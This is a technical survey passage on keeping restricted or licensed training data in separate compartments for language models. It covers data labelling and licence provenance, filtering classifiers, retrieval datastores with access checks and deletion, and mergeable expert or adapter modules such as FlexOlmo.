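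da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, drew their boundary row by row and measured its cost. They were building small classifiers that flag harmful prompts. Of their training rows, 75,112 came from datasets that allow commercial use, and 22,332 came from datasets that bar it or impose share-alike conditions. They trained one version of a small neural classifier on the commercial rows alone and another on both groups, with the same settings.

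They compared the two by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that were flagged correctly) with recall (the share of items the classifier should flag that it does flag). Averaged over seven kinds of harm, the score was 0.422 without the restricted rows and 0.427 with them. Including the restricted rows also raised the rate of false alarms on harmless prompts from 16.7 to 19.3 percent. Leaving them out therefore lowered the average score very little on this task. A possible exception was self-harm, the category with the fewest examples, where the score was 0.573 without the restricted rows and 0.645 with them. These figures all come from a single run of the neural model that needed the least compute, so the small differences may be noise. Still, a developer should check rare subjects separately, because an average can hide a drop in one of them.

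### What to record about each document

Novak and colleagues recommend that a company record the date, source, legal authority, consents and licences when it acquires data. Compartments need a little more. The record for one newspaper article might contain:

- the publisher, the article's identifier and the date of acquisition;
- the contract, the countries it covers and the date it ends;
- the permitted users and uses;
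- the risk class, who or what assigned it, and the version of any classifier involved;
- a digital fingerprint of the text, with links to known copies;
- every dataset derived from the article, including summaries and synthetic questions;
- the compartment, and the modules trained on it.

Google's engineers label data at the level of a single field, a row or a whole dataset, using a shared vocabulary. When an engineer submits code that stores data, a machine-learning tool suggests labels for the engineer to approve. Other software logs every read and write, and adds labels as programs transform the data. Before a training job starts, its owner must declare every input and output, and a policy engine checks the labels against often hundreds of rules. A further check during processing can drop individual records. Novak and colleagues prefer to find problems before training, because filters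 that remove too much data partway through can waste an expensive run.

They consider labels on whole datasets sufficient for most pretraining, where a few researchers work with a few very large datasets, and reserve row-level labels mainly for fine-tuning. Labelling whole datasets takes less work, but if a single record contains a location, the developer has to treat the entire dataset as location data. A developer who wants to split a web crawl into compartments will need row-level labels in pretraining as well.

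Some labels have to change. If a person can withdraw consent, Novak and colleagues suggest storing an identifier and looking up the person's current choice each time a program uses the data. This lookup is enough until a module trains on the record. After that, a withdrawal also has to prompt the developer to deal with any module that learned from it. Google's systems relabel some data automatically, marking the output of an anonymization program as anonymous. Novak and colleagues recommend that such a program also remove the "user data" label. If the anonymization fails, a private record could then enter an open compartment with labels that wrongly clear it for use. The white paper does not report how often Google's labels are wrong.

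### Copies and missing provenance

In *Cracks in The Stack*, Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025) examined The Stack v2, a public collection of source code for training models that is supposed to contain only code with a permissive licence or no licence. They used an archive of nearly all public code repositories to find where each file first appeared. Of 583 million files, about 90 million had appeared in more than one project, and for two thirds of those The Stack v2 listed the wrong project as the origin. About 1.02 million files labelled as permissive had come from projects with restrictive licences. This count is approximate because they inferred each file's licence from its project, and individual files can have their own. They also matched only identical files, so they missed copies with even one changed character.

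This complicates the choice of which duplicate to keep. When da Cruz Filho and colleagues found the same prompt in both groups, they kept the commercial copy. That is right if the owner released the text on both sets of terms. But if somebody copied restricted text and attached a permissive licence without permission, the rule puts restricted text in the open compartment. The developer should check which copy came first and who had the right to license the text.

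Duplicates also undermine removal. GPT-NL did not remove duplicates across collections, and van Oort and colleagues warn that three of its collections of government documents may contain the same items. If each were a compartment, deleting one could leave copies in the others. Comparing fingerprints across compartments finds exact copies, and searching for long runs of shared words finds edited ones. Quotations are harder to find, because a search that compares whole documents may miss a web page that reproduces two paragraphs of a news article but is otherwise new text. Missed quotations matter because a model can learn from short passages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, picked up some basic French from short French passages in English documents.

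For much public data, the developer can't establish the licence terms. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) audited datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Of the datasets with a permissive label, 96.5 percent lacked the full licence text, and only 2.3 percent had both that text and a copyright notice. The label may still be right when the text is missing, but the developer has little evidence for it. Terms can also be lost when developers build a model into an application. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that developers dropped restrictive terms and relicensed under permissive ones in 35.5 percent of such cases.

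Similarly, a Creative Commons notice at the bottom of a web page may refer only to the page's icons. GPT-NL kept only sites with consistent permissive notices in the header or footer, then checked the largest sites by hand. This left about 40 million Dutch tokens, out of roughly 2.8 billion that the crawl had found with some kind of Creative Commons mark.

The developer needs a default for records with missing labels. Novak and colleagues distinguish systems that "fail open", allowing use, from those that "fail closed", blocking it, and recommend failing closed for labels that matter to regulators. Failing closed would exclude nearly all the datasets in the 2026 audit if applied strictly to licence texts. As a compromise, the developer can put text of uncertain origin in a separate compartment that stays off until somebody has checked it. The developer still has to either accept the legal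 risk of training a module on that text or wait.

### Classifier errors

Licences are usually documented, but web pages on subjects such as virology aren't labelled as dangerous, so the developer needs a classifier to find the dangerous ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes a filter that removes biological knowledge useful for making weapons. A language model compiled a list of keywords from 24,453 relevant documents, and the filter flagged every document containing at least two of them. This flagged 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the documents in a later training stage, which used more specialized text. A second classifier, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then screened the flagged documents from the later stage and classified nearly half as harmless, which reduced the share to 4.96 percent. The team deliberately removed too much rather than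 too little.

Suppose a corpus of 10 billion tokens contains 40 million restricted ones, and the classifier has a recall of 95 percent. It finds 38 million restricted tokens and leaves 2 million in the open compartment, equivalent to 2,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each. If it also wrongly flags 1 percent of the open text, it sends almost 100 million harmless tokens to the restricted compartment, where they outnumber the restricted ones by more than two to one. If the developer lowers the threshold so that recall rises to 99 percent and the false alarm rate to 5 percent, only 400,000 restricted tokens remain in the open compartment, but nearly 500 million harmless ones move out of it.

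Harmless tokens that get flagged still train a module, so approved users benefit from them, and the developer can flag more liberally than with ordinary filtering. Users without approval don't get that benefit.

The missed 2 million tokens are more serious, because the guarantee of exact isolation covers only text in the restricted compartment. The core trains on the missed text as it does on any other open text, and switching off the module doesn't remove what the core learned from it. After a licence expires, 2,000 articles could still be in the weights. For dangerous knowledge, the severity depends on which documents the classifier missed, and these may well be unusual ones, such as papers in a language that was rare in its training examples. Roland and colleagues tested whether their design still worked when only half of the restricted text was labelled. Rathi and Radford found that poor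 labels make filtering less effective, but that a weak classifier can still work if the developer lowers its threshold and does enough pretraining.

### Overlapping subjects

Some documents would be hard to label even for a perfect reader. Rathi and Radford tried to keep medicine out of a model while preserving biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared a classifier that labels whole documents with one that labels single tokens, using context because a word like "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. For the same loss of medical ability, labelling tokens reduced the model's ability in biology less. In their largest models, labelling tokens made training on medical text about 7,000 times less efficient, compared with about 30 times for labelling documents.

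Token labels would let a developer divide one document between compartments, sending the sensitive passages to a module and the rest to the core. How well this isolates the passages depends on how the core's training handles the gaps. In one version of Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model could read the medical tokens but wasn't trained to predict them. They could still influence the weights, because the model used them as context for predicting later words. In the other version, the researchers replaced each medical token with a blank marker, which comes much closer to exact isolation. Restoring the missing ability by fine-tuning took about four times as many tokens in the second version as in the first.

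The largest models still did slightly worse on biology questions, though not on other subjects. Better labels can only partly fix this, because some text makes a model better at medicine without containing any medical facts. Moving the disputed biology into the restricted module makes the core safer but gives students and ordinary researchers a weaker model. Leaving it in the core gives them a stronger model but makes the core less safe. When the dispute is about a licence, the text usually has an owner who can settle it, but with dangerous knowledge the developer has to decide which error it would rather make.

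## Keeping restricted text in a searchable store outside the weights

Once the labels separate low-risk text from the rest, a developer can train the weights on the low-risk text alone and put the rest in a datastore. This design goes back to SILO, which Min and colleagues built in 2023. Earlier systems mostly searched text that had also been used in training, while SILO searches documents that were kept out of training.

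The team trained three models, each with 1.3 billion weights, on successively larger parts of their Open License Corpus, adding one licence category at a time. For their main retrieval experiments, they took the middle model, trained on public-domain text and permissively licensed software, and connected it to a datastore in two ways.

### Passages in the prompt

The simpler way is to put retrieved text in the prompt, the text a model receives as input. The developer cuts the restricted documents into overlapping blocks of 1,024 tokens and builds a keyword index of them. For each request, a search program scores the blocks by the words they share with the request, with rare words counting for more. It places the highest-scoring block before the request, and the model predicts the next token from both. If the developer deletes a document, the search can no longer return it.

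This method works with any model, including one the developer can reach only through another company's interface. Most products that answer questions about a set of documents use some version of it, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

### Prediction from nearest neighbours

A nearest-neighbour language model uses the datastore to change the next-token probabilities directly. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method. To build the datastore, the developer runs the trained model once over the archive. At each position, the model turns the preceding words into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the context. The datastore keeps that vector with the token that came next, so an archive of 400 million tokens produces 400 million entries.

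To predict a token, the model computes a vector for the current text, and the search finds the *k* entries with the closest vectors. Each neighbour *i* supports the token stored with it, and closer neighbours count for more:

*p*_kNN(*y*) ∝ Σ exp(−*d*ᵢ), summed over the neighbours whose stored token is *y*,

where *d*ᵢ is the neighbour's distance from the current text. The system then mixes this with the model's own probability:

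*p* = λ·*p*_kNN + (1−λ)·*p*_LM.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the prediction depends on the store. Khandelwal and colleagues got the best results with λ at 0.25 when the store held the model's own training text, and at 0.65 when it held a different kind of text.

Suppose a newspaper's archive has an article about a bridge inquiry led by a judge named Okafor. A subscriber's text reads "The judge who led the bridge inquiry was". The model, trained on open text, gives "Okafor" a probability of 0.02 and "Smith" 0.10. The search returns three neighbours. Two come from the article, at distances 1 and 2, and both have "Okafor" as the next token. The third comes from another story, at distance 2, and has "Smith". Their weights are *e*⁻¹ = 0.368, *e*⁻² = 0.135 and 0.135, so *p*_kNN is 0.788 for "Okafor" and 0.212 for "Smith".

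Now the developer deletes the article. The search returns the next-closest entries in its place, both at distance 3, one with "Smith" and one with "Jones". With λ at 0.25, the probabilities are:

| Next token | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Okafor | 0.25 × 0.788 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.212 | 0.25 × 0 + 0.75 × 0.02 = 0.015 |
| Smith | 0.25 × 0.212 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.128 | 0.25 × 0.788 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.272 |

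The deletion needed no retraining. The remaining 0.015 comes from weights that were never trained on the article, although they may have been trained on a copy that the developer failed to label.

Early results suggested that a store might replace training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia, and it had a perplexity of 19.6. Adding a store of about 3 billion tokens lowered this to 13.7, better than the 15.2 of a model trained on all 3 billion.

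### How much of the gap SILO closed

Min and colleagues compared their models with Pythia, a model of about the same size and training compute, trained mostly on restricted text. They first tested the weights alone on 14 kinds of text. The middle SILO model nearly matched Pythia on court opinions (a perplexity of 5.7 against 5.6) but was far behind on news (23.3 against 12.0). Across all 14 kinds, it averaged 17.3 against Pythia's 11.4. They then added a datastore for each of eight kinds of text that the model's training data covered poorly or left out.

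| Test text | SILO, weights alone | With a passage in the prompt | With nearest neighbours | Pythia, weights alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Medical grant abstracts | 19.2 | 18.5 | 15.0 | 11.1 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Enron company emails | 13.2 | 9.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
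| Amazon reviews | 34.9 | 33.7 | 26.0 | 23.0 |
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 15.6 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| Average | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

Retrieving nearest neighbours closed about 90 percent of the gap between SILO's and Pythia's averages, and adding passages to the prompt closed 27 percent. With nearest neighbours, SILO ended up well ahead of Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, which offset the types of text where it stayed behind. It closed only about half of the gap on Wikipedia and the grant abstracts, and 28 percent on books.

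Two choices in the set-up also favoured SILO. Each store contained text from the same source as the test, whereas a real developer may have to answer unpredictable questions from one large store. Pythia also had no store, and when the team gave it one, it improved too and stayed ahead of SILO.

To find out why nearest neighbours did better, the team swapped parts of Pythia into SILO. Using Pythia's predictions for *p*_LM helped a lot, while using Pythia to compute the vectors helped little. SILO's weights were therefore good at recognizing similar contexts in unfamiliar text but poor at predicting what came next. A passage in the prompt can help only through the model's own predictions, so a weak core limits the prompt method more than nearest neighbours, and a stronger core should make it more competitive.

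The team also tested removal with the seven Harry Potter novels. They measured perplexity on each book with the other six in the store, and again with those six removed. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other books and 16.5 without them, close to the 17.4 from the weights alone. This shows that the stored books had been improving the model's predictions and that deleting them ended that improvement. But *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 studies of ways to protect retrieval systems, points out that a change in likelihood does not measure what text a system gives its users.

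### Openly licensed text is less scarce than it was

SILO assumed there was too little openly licensed text, on too few subjects, to train a good model. That fairly described its own 0.85-terabyte corpus. Two years later, *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) released 7.6 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, patents, parliamentary debates, textbooks and transcripts of more than a million YouTube videos. The collection includes text under attribution licences, which SILO's main model was not trained on. It is stricter in one respect, leaving out Hacker News, a discussion site that SILO treated as permissively licensed but that Kandpal and colleagues say has no open licence.

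They used a filtered version of the corpus to train two models with 7 billion weights, Comma v0.1-1T and Comma v0.1-2T, on one and two trillion tokens. On more than half of the benchmarks, Comma v0.1-1T beat models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text. It did well on academic knowledge and code but poorly on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test everyday common sense. The team suspects the corpus has too few personal blogs, tutorials and pages about hobbies and sports.

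The amount of available text is still a constraint, and the team repeated some sources up to 16 times to reach two trillion tokens. Qwen3 8B, trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better than both Comma models on most benchmarks. But it was trained on 18 to 36 times as many tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to licensing.

Newer collections are meant to fill gaps in earlier ones. *The German Commons* (2025) offers 154 billion tokens of openly licensed German. *MixtureVitae* (2025) adds synthetic text, generated from permissively licensed models and sources, and reports better results than other permissive datasets. *Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025), a comparison by a team with several of the same members, found that a model trained on MixtureVitae nearly matched one trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset, on average over 11 tests. The MixtureVitae model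 did well mostly because of two tests that reward instruction-like text, and FineWeb-Edu led by 0.64 to 0.59 on the other nine. The comparison concludes that a dataset's licensing status alone doesn't predict how good the model will be.

A developer can now use open text to train a much better core model than SILO had. But open collections won't include last week's paywalled news, a hospital's records or a client's private code, so the datastore is still useful for these.

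### Checking permission before the search

Ordinary search ranks passages by relevance regardless of who is asking, so a datastore with several compartments needs another way to enforce its access policy. In *Securing the Agent*, Arceo and Narsing (2026) put documents from three invented departments (finance, engineering and legal) in one store and had users from one department ask about another's documents. Without a permission check, 98 to 100 percent of these queries returned text the user had no right to see. With a check built into retrieval, none did, and the check added about 19 milliseconds to a process that takes seconds. The check also stopped all 90 attempts to trick the system with instructions hidden in the request, since no wording can make the store return a passage that the user's permissions exclude.

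Access rules should be applied before the model reads a restricted passage, because a filter that checks the finished answer for copied sentences can miss a paraphrase, or a conclusion that the model could not have reached without the passage. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, makes this argument about personal assistants that remember conversations with several people. In the proposed system, each memory carries a list of the people present when the assistant recorded it, and enters the prompt only if everyone now in the conversation is on the list. Across 10,000 simulated histories, none of the system's 200,000 prompts contained a forbidden memory, compared with 82 percent of prompts when search ran without the rule. The system also found more of the memories that people were entitled to see, because forbidden ones no longer took up places in the results. A summary drawn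 from several memories is open only to people allowed to see all of them, and a document under two licences needs the same rule.

Some systems fetch the most relevant passages, then remove the forbidden ones before they reach the model. One version of Arceo and Narsing's system did this and leaked nothing, but it became useless as the store grew. With 100 passages in the store, the five results included everything they should have. With 50,000, the share of relevant passages found fell to 0.2 percent, because other departments' documents filled the results and the filter then removed them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) also points out that this design relies entirely on the filter, since the store has already returned the forbidden passage by the time the filter runs. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which this arrangement exposed unauthorized text in 86.1 percent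 of queries. That figure probably differs from Arceo and Narsing's zero because it counts what the search sends to the filter, while theirs counts what gets past it.

It is better to apply the permissions during the search, so that it considers only passages the user may see. However, *Attribute Filtering in Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (2025), an experimental study of such searches, found that performance is still unstable with category labels, the kind a compartment uses. For the most sensitive compartments, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends a physically separate store, which costs more because documents that several groups may see need several copies. It also keeps a check after the search as a backup, and *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise advises verifying permissions again before text reaches the model.

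A fixed rule should decide who gets access. *ARBITER* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to judge whether a user's role permits access. The model was right 85 percent of the time, slightly less often than a simple table of roles. A fixed rule still depends on correct labels, and an article filed in the wrong compartment will reach the wrong people no matter how early the system checks permission.

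These methods don't control what the weights already contain. Arceo and Narsing exclude that problem from their guarantee, and SILO avoids it by keeping restricted text out of training. Restricting modules inside the weights requires different methods.

### What deletion can leave behind

Many databases delete a record by marking it as deleted so that searches skip it. *Ghost Vectors* (Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues, 2026) examined three implementations of a common type of index and found that deleted vectors remained on disk, where anyone with access to the raw files could read them. The researchers identified the right person from vectors of face photographs up to 99 percent of the time. Text may be harder to recover. Liu and colleagues note that the attack reconstructed almost nothing from clinical notes, though they attribute this to a weak reconstruction tool. Chakraborttii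 and colleagues propose encrypting the vectors and destroying the key on deletion, which took 2.5 milliseconds for 500 records.

A deleted document can still leave a trace in the search index. SILO speeds up its search by grouping vectors into 4,096 clusters, whose centres it learns from a sample of the store. If the sample included a deleted article, the article still has a tiny effect on which neighbours the search finds. Switching off the whole store gives exact isolation, but after deleting a single document, the developer has to rebuild the index to get the same guarantee.

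### Speed, space and reasoning

Retrieval moves some computation from training to every answer. On one graphics card, SILO processed 1,829 tokens of Wikipedia per second using its weights alone. Adding passages retrieved from a store of 1.2 billion tokens to the prompt reduced the speed to 420 tokens per second. Nearest-neighbour prediction, which searches the store again for every token, processed 32 per second, even with a smaller store of 410 million tokens. The machine had a slow disk, so better hardware would narrow the difference. The vectors can also take up far more space than the text. In a later test, *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) used 44 gigabytes to store the vectors for 2.2 gigabytes of text. SILO compressed its vectors to under 2 percent of their original size, with a small loss in accuracy.

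A prompt has room for only a limited number of retrieved passages. One SILO block was half as long as the longest text the model had trained on. Current models accept far longer prompts, but answering a question about how a newspaper's coverage of housing changed over twenty years might draw on thousands of articles, and the search will supply only a handful.

A more basic limit is that looking text up does not teach a model what training on it would. Geng and colleagues tested this with nearest-neighbour versions of three larger models, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They built one store from Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another from about 3,900 mathematics textbooks. The textbooks lowered Llama 2's perplexity on mathematical text from 7.9 to 7.2, but its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8 to 13.5 percent. The stores helped with tasks that need only pattern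 matching, such as judging whether a review is positive, but mostly hurt performance on tasks that require reasoning.

Better search would not fully solve this. Even when the researchers made sure the correct answer was always among the neighbours, Llama 3 got only about half the questions right on two question-answering benchmarks. One question asked for an actor who had appeared in two particular television series. The search found the cast of one series, and the model had no way to combine it with the cast of the other.

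These results weaken the claim that SILO matches a model trained on restricted text, because most of the evidence for it is perplexity scores. SILO also matched Pythia on ten classification tasks, averaging 71.1 percent against 70.8, but most of these tasks involved pattern matching. Geng and colleagues did not test putting passages in the prompt, where a capable model can reason about them as it would about any other text. This approach may be enough for a store of facts and documents, but a developer who wants the model to get better at virology or programming has to train some weights on the restricted text.

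### Quotation and the right to keep a copy

A permission check decides who may draw on a passage but doesn't restrict what they do with it. A newspaper, for example, may want to let subscribers ask questions about its archive without letting them extract whole articles, but a model with an article in its prompt will readily copy it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, models with no safeguards reproduced runs of 20 tokens from 64 to 89 percent of the passages they were not supposed to quote. A filter that blanked out any eight-word sequence found in the source reduced this to zero, but a user who could ask three questions, adapting each to the last reply, still recovered 48 percent of the hidden facts from one model. The filter may be enough for the newspaper, since copyright doesn't cover bare facts, but it would not protect a hospital that needs to keep the facts themselves secret. Only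 16 of the 118 studies in the survey consider an authorized user as a possible attacker.

The datastore is also a copy of the text. Courts disagree about whether weights contain the works they were trained on, but a store of articles plainly contains the articles. So does a nearest-neighbour store, because it keeps every token of the archive, and reading the tokens in order gives back the text. Min and colleagues acknowledge that SILO does not remove the need for permission. They argue that easy removal and visible sources would strengthen a fair use defence in the United States, but no court has tested this defence for a system like theirs. In Europe, the Advocate General's opinion in the Google case is unfavourable to retrieval.

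They also suggest that owners might permit use in a datastore more readily than use in training, perhaps with a payment each time a passage contributes to an answer. Such a contract would have to cover the stored vectors as well as the files, and limit how much of a passage an answer may quote.

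## Training separate experts or adapters on separate data

When looking up text is not enough, the developer can train a separate module on each compartment and then attach the modules to a shared core. Training the modules is easier than making them work as one model when they have never been trained together.

*DEMix Layers* (2021) described a transformer with one feed-forward expert for each domain of text. A developer could mix the experts to handle unfamiliar text, add an expert for a new domain, or remove the expert for an unwanted one. *Branch-Train-Merge* (2022) trained a whole language model on each domain, such as law or science, with no communication between the training runs. The system then combined the models' predictions or averaged their weights into a single model.

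*Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) also trained copies of one pretrained model on different data. It then placed the copies' feed-forward networks side by side as experts in a single model, averaged their attention weights, and fine-tuned the result. This fine-tuning trains the experts to work as one model, but it defeats the purpose of compartments because one party must hold all the datasets at once, and every weight may afterwards depend on all of them.

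### How FlexOlmo joins experts that never trained together

FlexOlmo, which Shi and colleagues built at the Allen Institute for AI and several universities, does without the joint training. It starts from a public model, trained on text that anyone may use. Each data owner takes a copy and works on its own computers:

1. The owner adds a second feed-forward network beside the existing one in every layer, with the same starting weights.
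2. It freezes the original network, which becomes the public expert, along with the attention weights.
3. It trains only the new network, and the part of the router that belongs to it, on its own data.

The owner then shares the new weights and keeps the data. During training, the public expert still processes part of the text, so the new expert learns to work alongside it. All the owners train against the same frozen model, which also keeps their experts compatible with one another. Shi and colleagues call the public model an anchor for this reason.

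In the merged model, each layer processes a token's vector *x* as follows:

*y* = Σ softmax(*r*(*x*))ᵢ *M*ᵢ(*x*), summed over the *k* experts with the highest scores,

*r*(*x*) = *W*ᵣ*x*.

Here *M*ᵢ is expert *i*, and *r*(*x*) is the list of router scores. Softmax turns the scores into shares by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. Row *i* of the matrix *W*ᵣ is expert *i*'s router embedding, **r**ᵢ. Expert *i*'s score is the dot product **r**ᵢ · *x*, which is high when the token's vector *x* points in the same direction as **r**ᵢ.

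Normally a developer trains all of *W*ᵣ together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, each owner produces its own row. It takes a sample *S*ᵢ of 1,000 documents, uses an existing model *E* to turn each document into a vector, and averages the vectors:

**r**ᵢ = (1/|*S*ᵢ|) Σ *E*(*d*), summed over the documents *d* in *S*ᵢ.

This gives the row a sensible starting point, and the owner then fine-tunes the row along with the expert. The public expert's row stays frozen, so all owners measure their scores against the same reference.

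To merge the experts, the developer puts the networks side by side and stacks their rows. Suppose a token scores 3 for a newspaper's expert, 2 for the public expert and 1 for a code expert, and the layer runs the top two. The newspaper's expert gets a share of 0.67 and the public expert 0.24. If the newspaper leaves, the developer deletes its network and its row. For the same token, the public expert then gets 0.73 and the code expert 0.27, without any retraining. The isolation is exact because the remaining weights never depended on the newspaper's articles.

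Training in pairs leaves one gap. The newspaper's row learns to compete with the public expert but never meets the row of a fiction publisher. It could learn to score highly on any polished prose, which would be enough to beat the public expert, and after the merger it would take tokens that belong to the fiction expert. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number *b*ᵢ, the bias, to each owner's score, so that the layer prefers expert *i* to the public expert only if

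**r**ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ > **r**_pub · *x*.

The expert is now chosen only if it outscores the other experts by a margin. This restricts it more closely to text like the owner's and reduces its overlap with the other experts.

The developer can also tune the router after merging, without seeing any private data. Each owner trains a small classifier to distinguish its documents from public ones, then selects the public documents that the classifier rates most like its own. The developer tunes all the router's rows on these selected documents and other public text. Because the private data guided the selection, some of its influence may remain in the router after an owner leaves.

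### What the experts added

The public model had 7 billion weights and trained on a trillion tokens of web text, from which the team had removed news and creative writing. The team used seven datasets to simulate closed data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens. The merged model had 37 billion weights and used about 20 billion of them for each token, because each layer ran four of its eight experts.

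The team compared methods on a smaller version with four datasets: the public text, mathematics, educational texts and code. The table gives average scores over eight groups of tests.

| System | Average |
|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 |
| Code expert alone | 27.5 |
| Educational expert alone | 37.2 |
| Mathematics expert alone | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with the final training on public text only | 40.0 |
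| Weighted average of the separate models' weights | 42.2 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, combining predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo, without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo, with router tuning | 47.8 |
| Unrestricted training on all the data, equal compute | 46.3 |
| Unrestricted training on all the data, equal data | 51.5 |

The anchor matters most. Training the experts without it lowered the score before router tuning from 46.7 to 38.8, barely above the public model's score. Removing only the bias lowered the score to 45.8.

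FlexOlmo's average score is 30 percent higher than the public model's, although the paper's abstract reports a 41 percent gain. About two thirds of the improvement comes from mathematics (8.1 to 50.7) and code (1.0 to 17.3), which the public model could barely do. Gains on general tests were much smaller. For example, the score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, rose from 57.0 to 59.9. FlexOlmo also scored lower on code than Branch-Train-Merge (22.3) and the code expert alone (22.4), so merging can lose some of what an expert learned.

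Comparing FlexOlmo with the two unrestricted models shows roughly how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart. Training an ordinary mixture of experts takes about twice as much compute as training FlexOlmo on the same amount of data. The unrestricted model trained with equal compute therefore saw only half the data, and it scored slightly below FlexOlmo. The one trained on equal data scored 3.7 points above FlexOlmo. A developer with limited compute may lose nothing by separating the data, while one with compute to spare gives up some performance. These scores come from only 100 questions per subtask, so differences of a point or so may be noise.

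In a comparison using all eight datasets and a larger set of tests, the public model averaged 42.4, Branch-Train-Merge 47.6 and FlexOlmo 52.4. The comparison did not include an unrestricted model. The team also added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model trained on 4 trillion tokens. The expanded model scored 52.8, while OLMo 2, an ordinary model developed from the same checkpoint with the same training compute, scored 49.8. However, the expanded model needed 2.5 times as much computation as OLMo 2 to produce each answer.

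Removing the news expert lowered the score for writing news and left the other scores largely unchanged, as a developer would hope. But the test is a weak measure of what the news data contributed. The model had to continue an article from its first 32 tokens, and another language model graded the result for journalistic quality, coherence and fluency, but not for factual accuracy. The public model scored 76.0 without the news data and the full system scored 80.7, so the score had little room to fall. Checking whether a newspaper's reporting is gone from the model would require questions about that newspaper's stories.

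### Weak look-alikes and frozen layers

In *MetaMoE*, Jiang, Chen and Pan (2026) tested FlexOlmo's method on a much smaller scale, by fine-tuning existing models. They treated three sets of common-sense questions as three owners' private data. With an 8-billion-weight language model, FlexOlmo's method scored 77.5 percent, combining the separate models' predictions scored 79.8, and averaging their weights scored 80.5. The order reversed on photographs of pets and flowers and satellite images of land. With the smaller of two image models, FlexOlmo's method scored 92.9 percent and averaging the weights scored 74.2.

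A likely explanation is that the three question sets are so similar that their models' weights can still be averaged, whereas the image collections have little in common. If so, the simpler methods are also worth trying when a developer has several compartments of similar text. These tests used one expert per token and a few hundred look-alike examples per owner, so they are weak evidence of how FlexOlmo performs after 50 billion tokens of training.

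Jiang and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to how owners choose look-alikes. The public documents most similar to an owner's data tend to resemble one another, so they cover only a narrow part of that data. Choosing for variety as well as similarity raised FlexOlmo's score on the questions from 77.5 to 79.8 percent. The group's own method, MetaMoE, also trains each expert partly on its look-alikes, then trains the router and all the experts together on everyone's look-alikes. It scored 81.6 percent, about the same as a model trained on the pooled private data.

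That last step keeps the data private but loses exact isolation. While the experts train together, each adjusts to the others' outputs, so one company's data indirectly influences another company's expert. Deleting the first company's expert therefore doesn't remove all of its data's influence. FlexOlmo avoids this by leaving the experts unchanged after merging.

Freezing the shared layers can also limit what experts learn in later stages of training, which teach a pretrained model to behave in particular ways, such as following instructions or calling other software. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to these stages. To use software tools, the model had to learn new special tokens, whose vectors belong to the shared part of the model. A tool-use expert scored 20.3 with that part frozen, barely above the 19.6 of a model with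 no such training, but 46.4 with the vectors and the output layer unfrozen. A mathematics expert also failed to improve through reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, while the shared layers stayed frozen.

The BAR method gradually unfreezes the shared layers as training proceeds, then averages the different versions of those layers when it merges the experts. With experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety, the combined model scored 49.1 across seven categories, compared with 50.5 for retraining on everything, including the large domain datasets. BAR also makes upgrades easier. Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category's score by as much as two points.

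However, the averaged layers carry some influence from every expert, and they stay active even when a user isn't allowed to use one of those experts. Switching that expert off therefore gives only approximate isolation. To remove an expert permanently, the developer could keep each expert's version of the shared layers, recompute the average without the removed expert's version, and retrain the router. That should restore exact isolation, and it would take fairly little compute because Morrison and colleagues needed only 5 percent of the fine-tuning data to train the router. But a developer with many different access policies would need a different average for each.

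The anchor is also difficult to replace because each expert has learned to work with that particular public model. Morrison and colleagues say that upgrading it currently means retraining every expert. If the data owners trained their own experts, as in FlexOlmo, each owner would have to retrain, and any owner that had since deleted its data would be unable to.

### One adapter for each access group

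A FlexOlmo expert has about 4.3 billion weights, which is a lot for a hospital department or a small client. AdapterSwap (Fleshman et al.) instead gives each access group a LoRA adapter. It turns each request into a vector and ranks the adapters by how closely the request resembles the text each one was trained on. It excludes adapters the user isn't allowed to use, then applies the highest-ranked of the rest to the base model.

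In one example, a cardiologist and a hospital finance employee both ask what an average cardiac visit costs. The answer to the cardiologist can draw on patients' payments. The answer to the finance employee draws on payroll and supplies, so it gives the cost to the hospital without revealing any patient's records.

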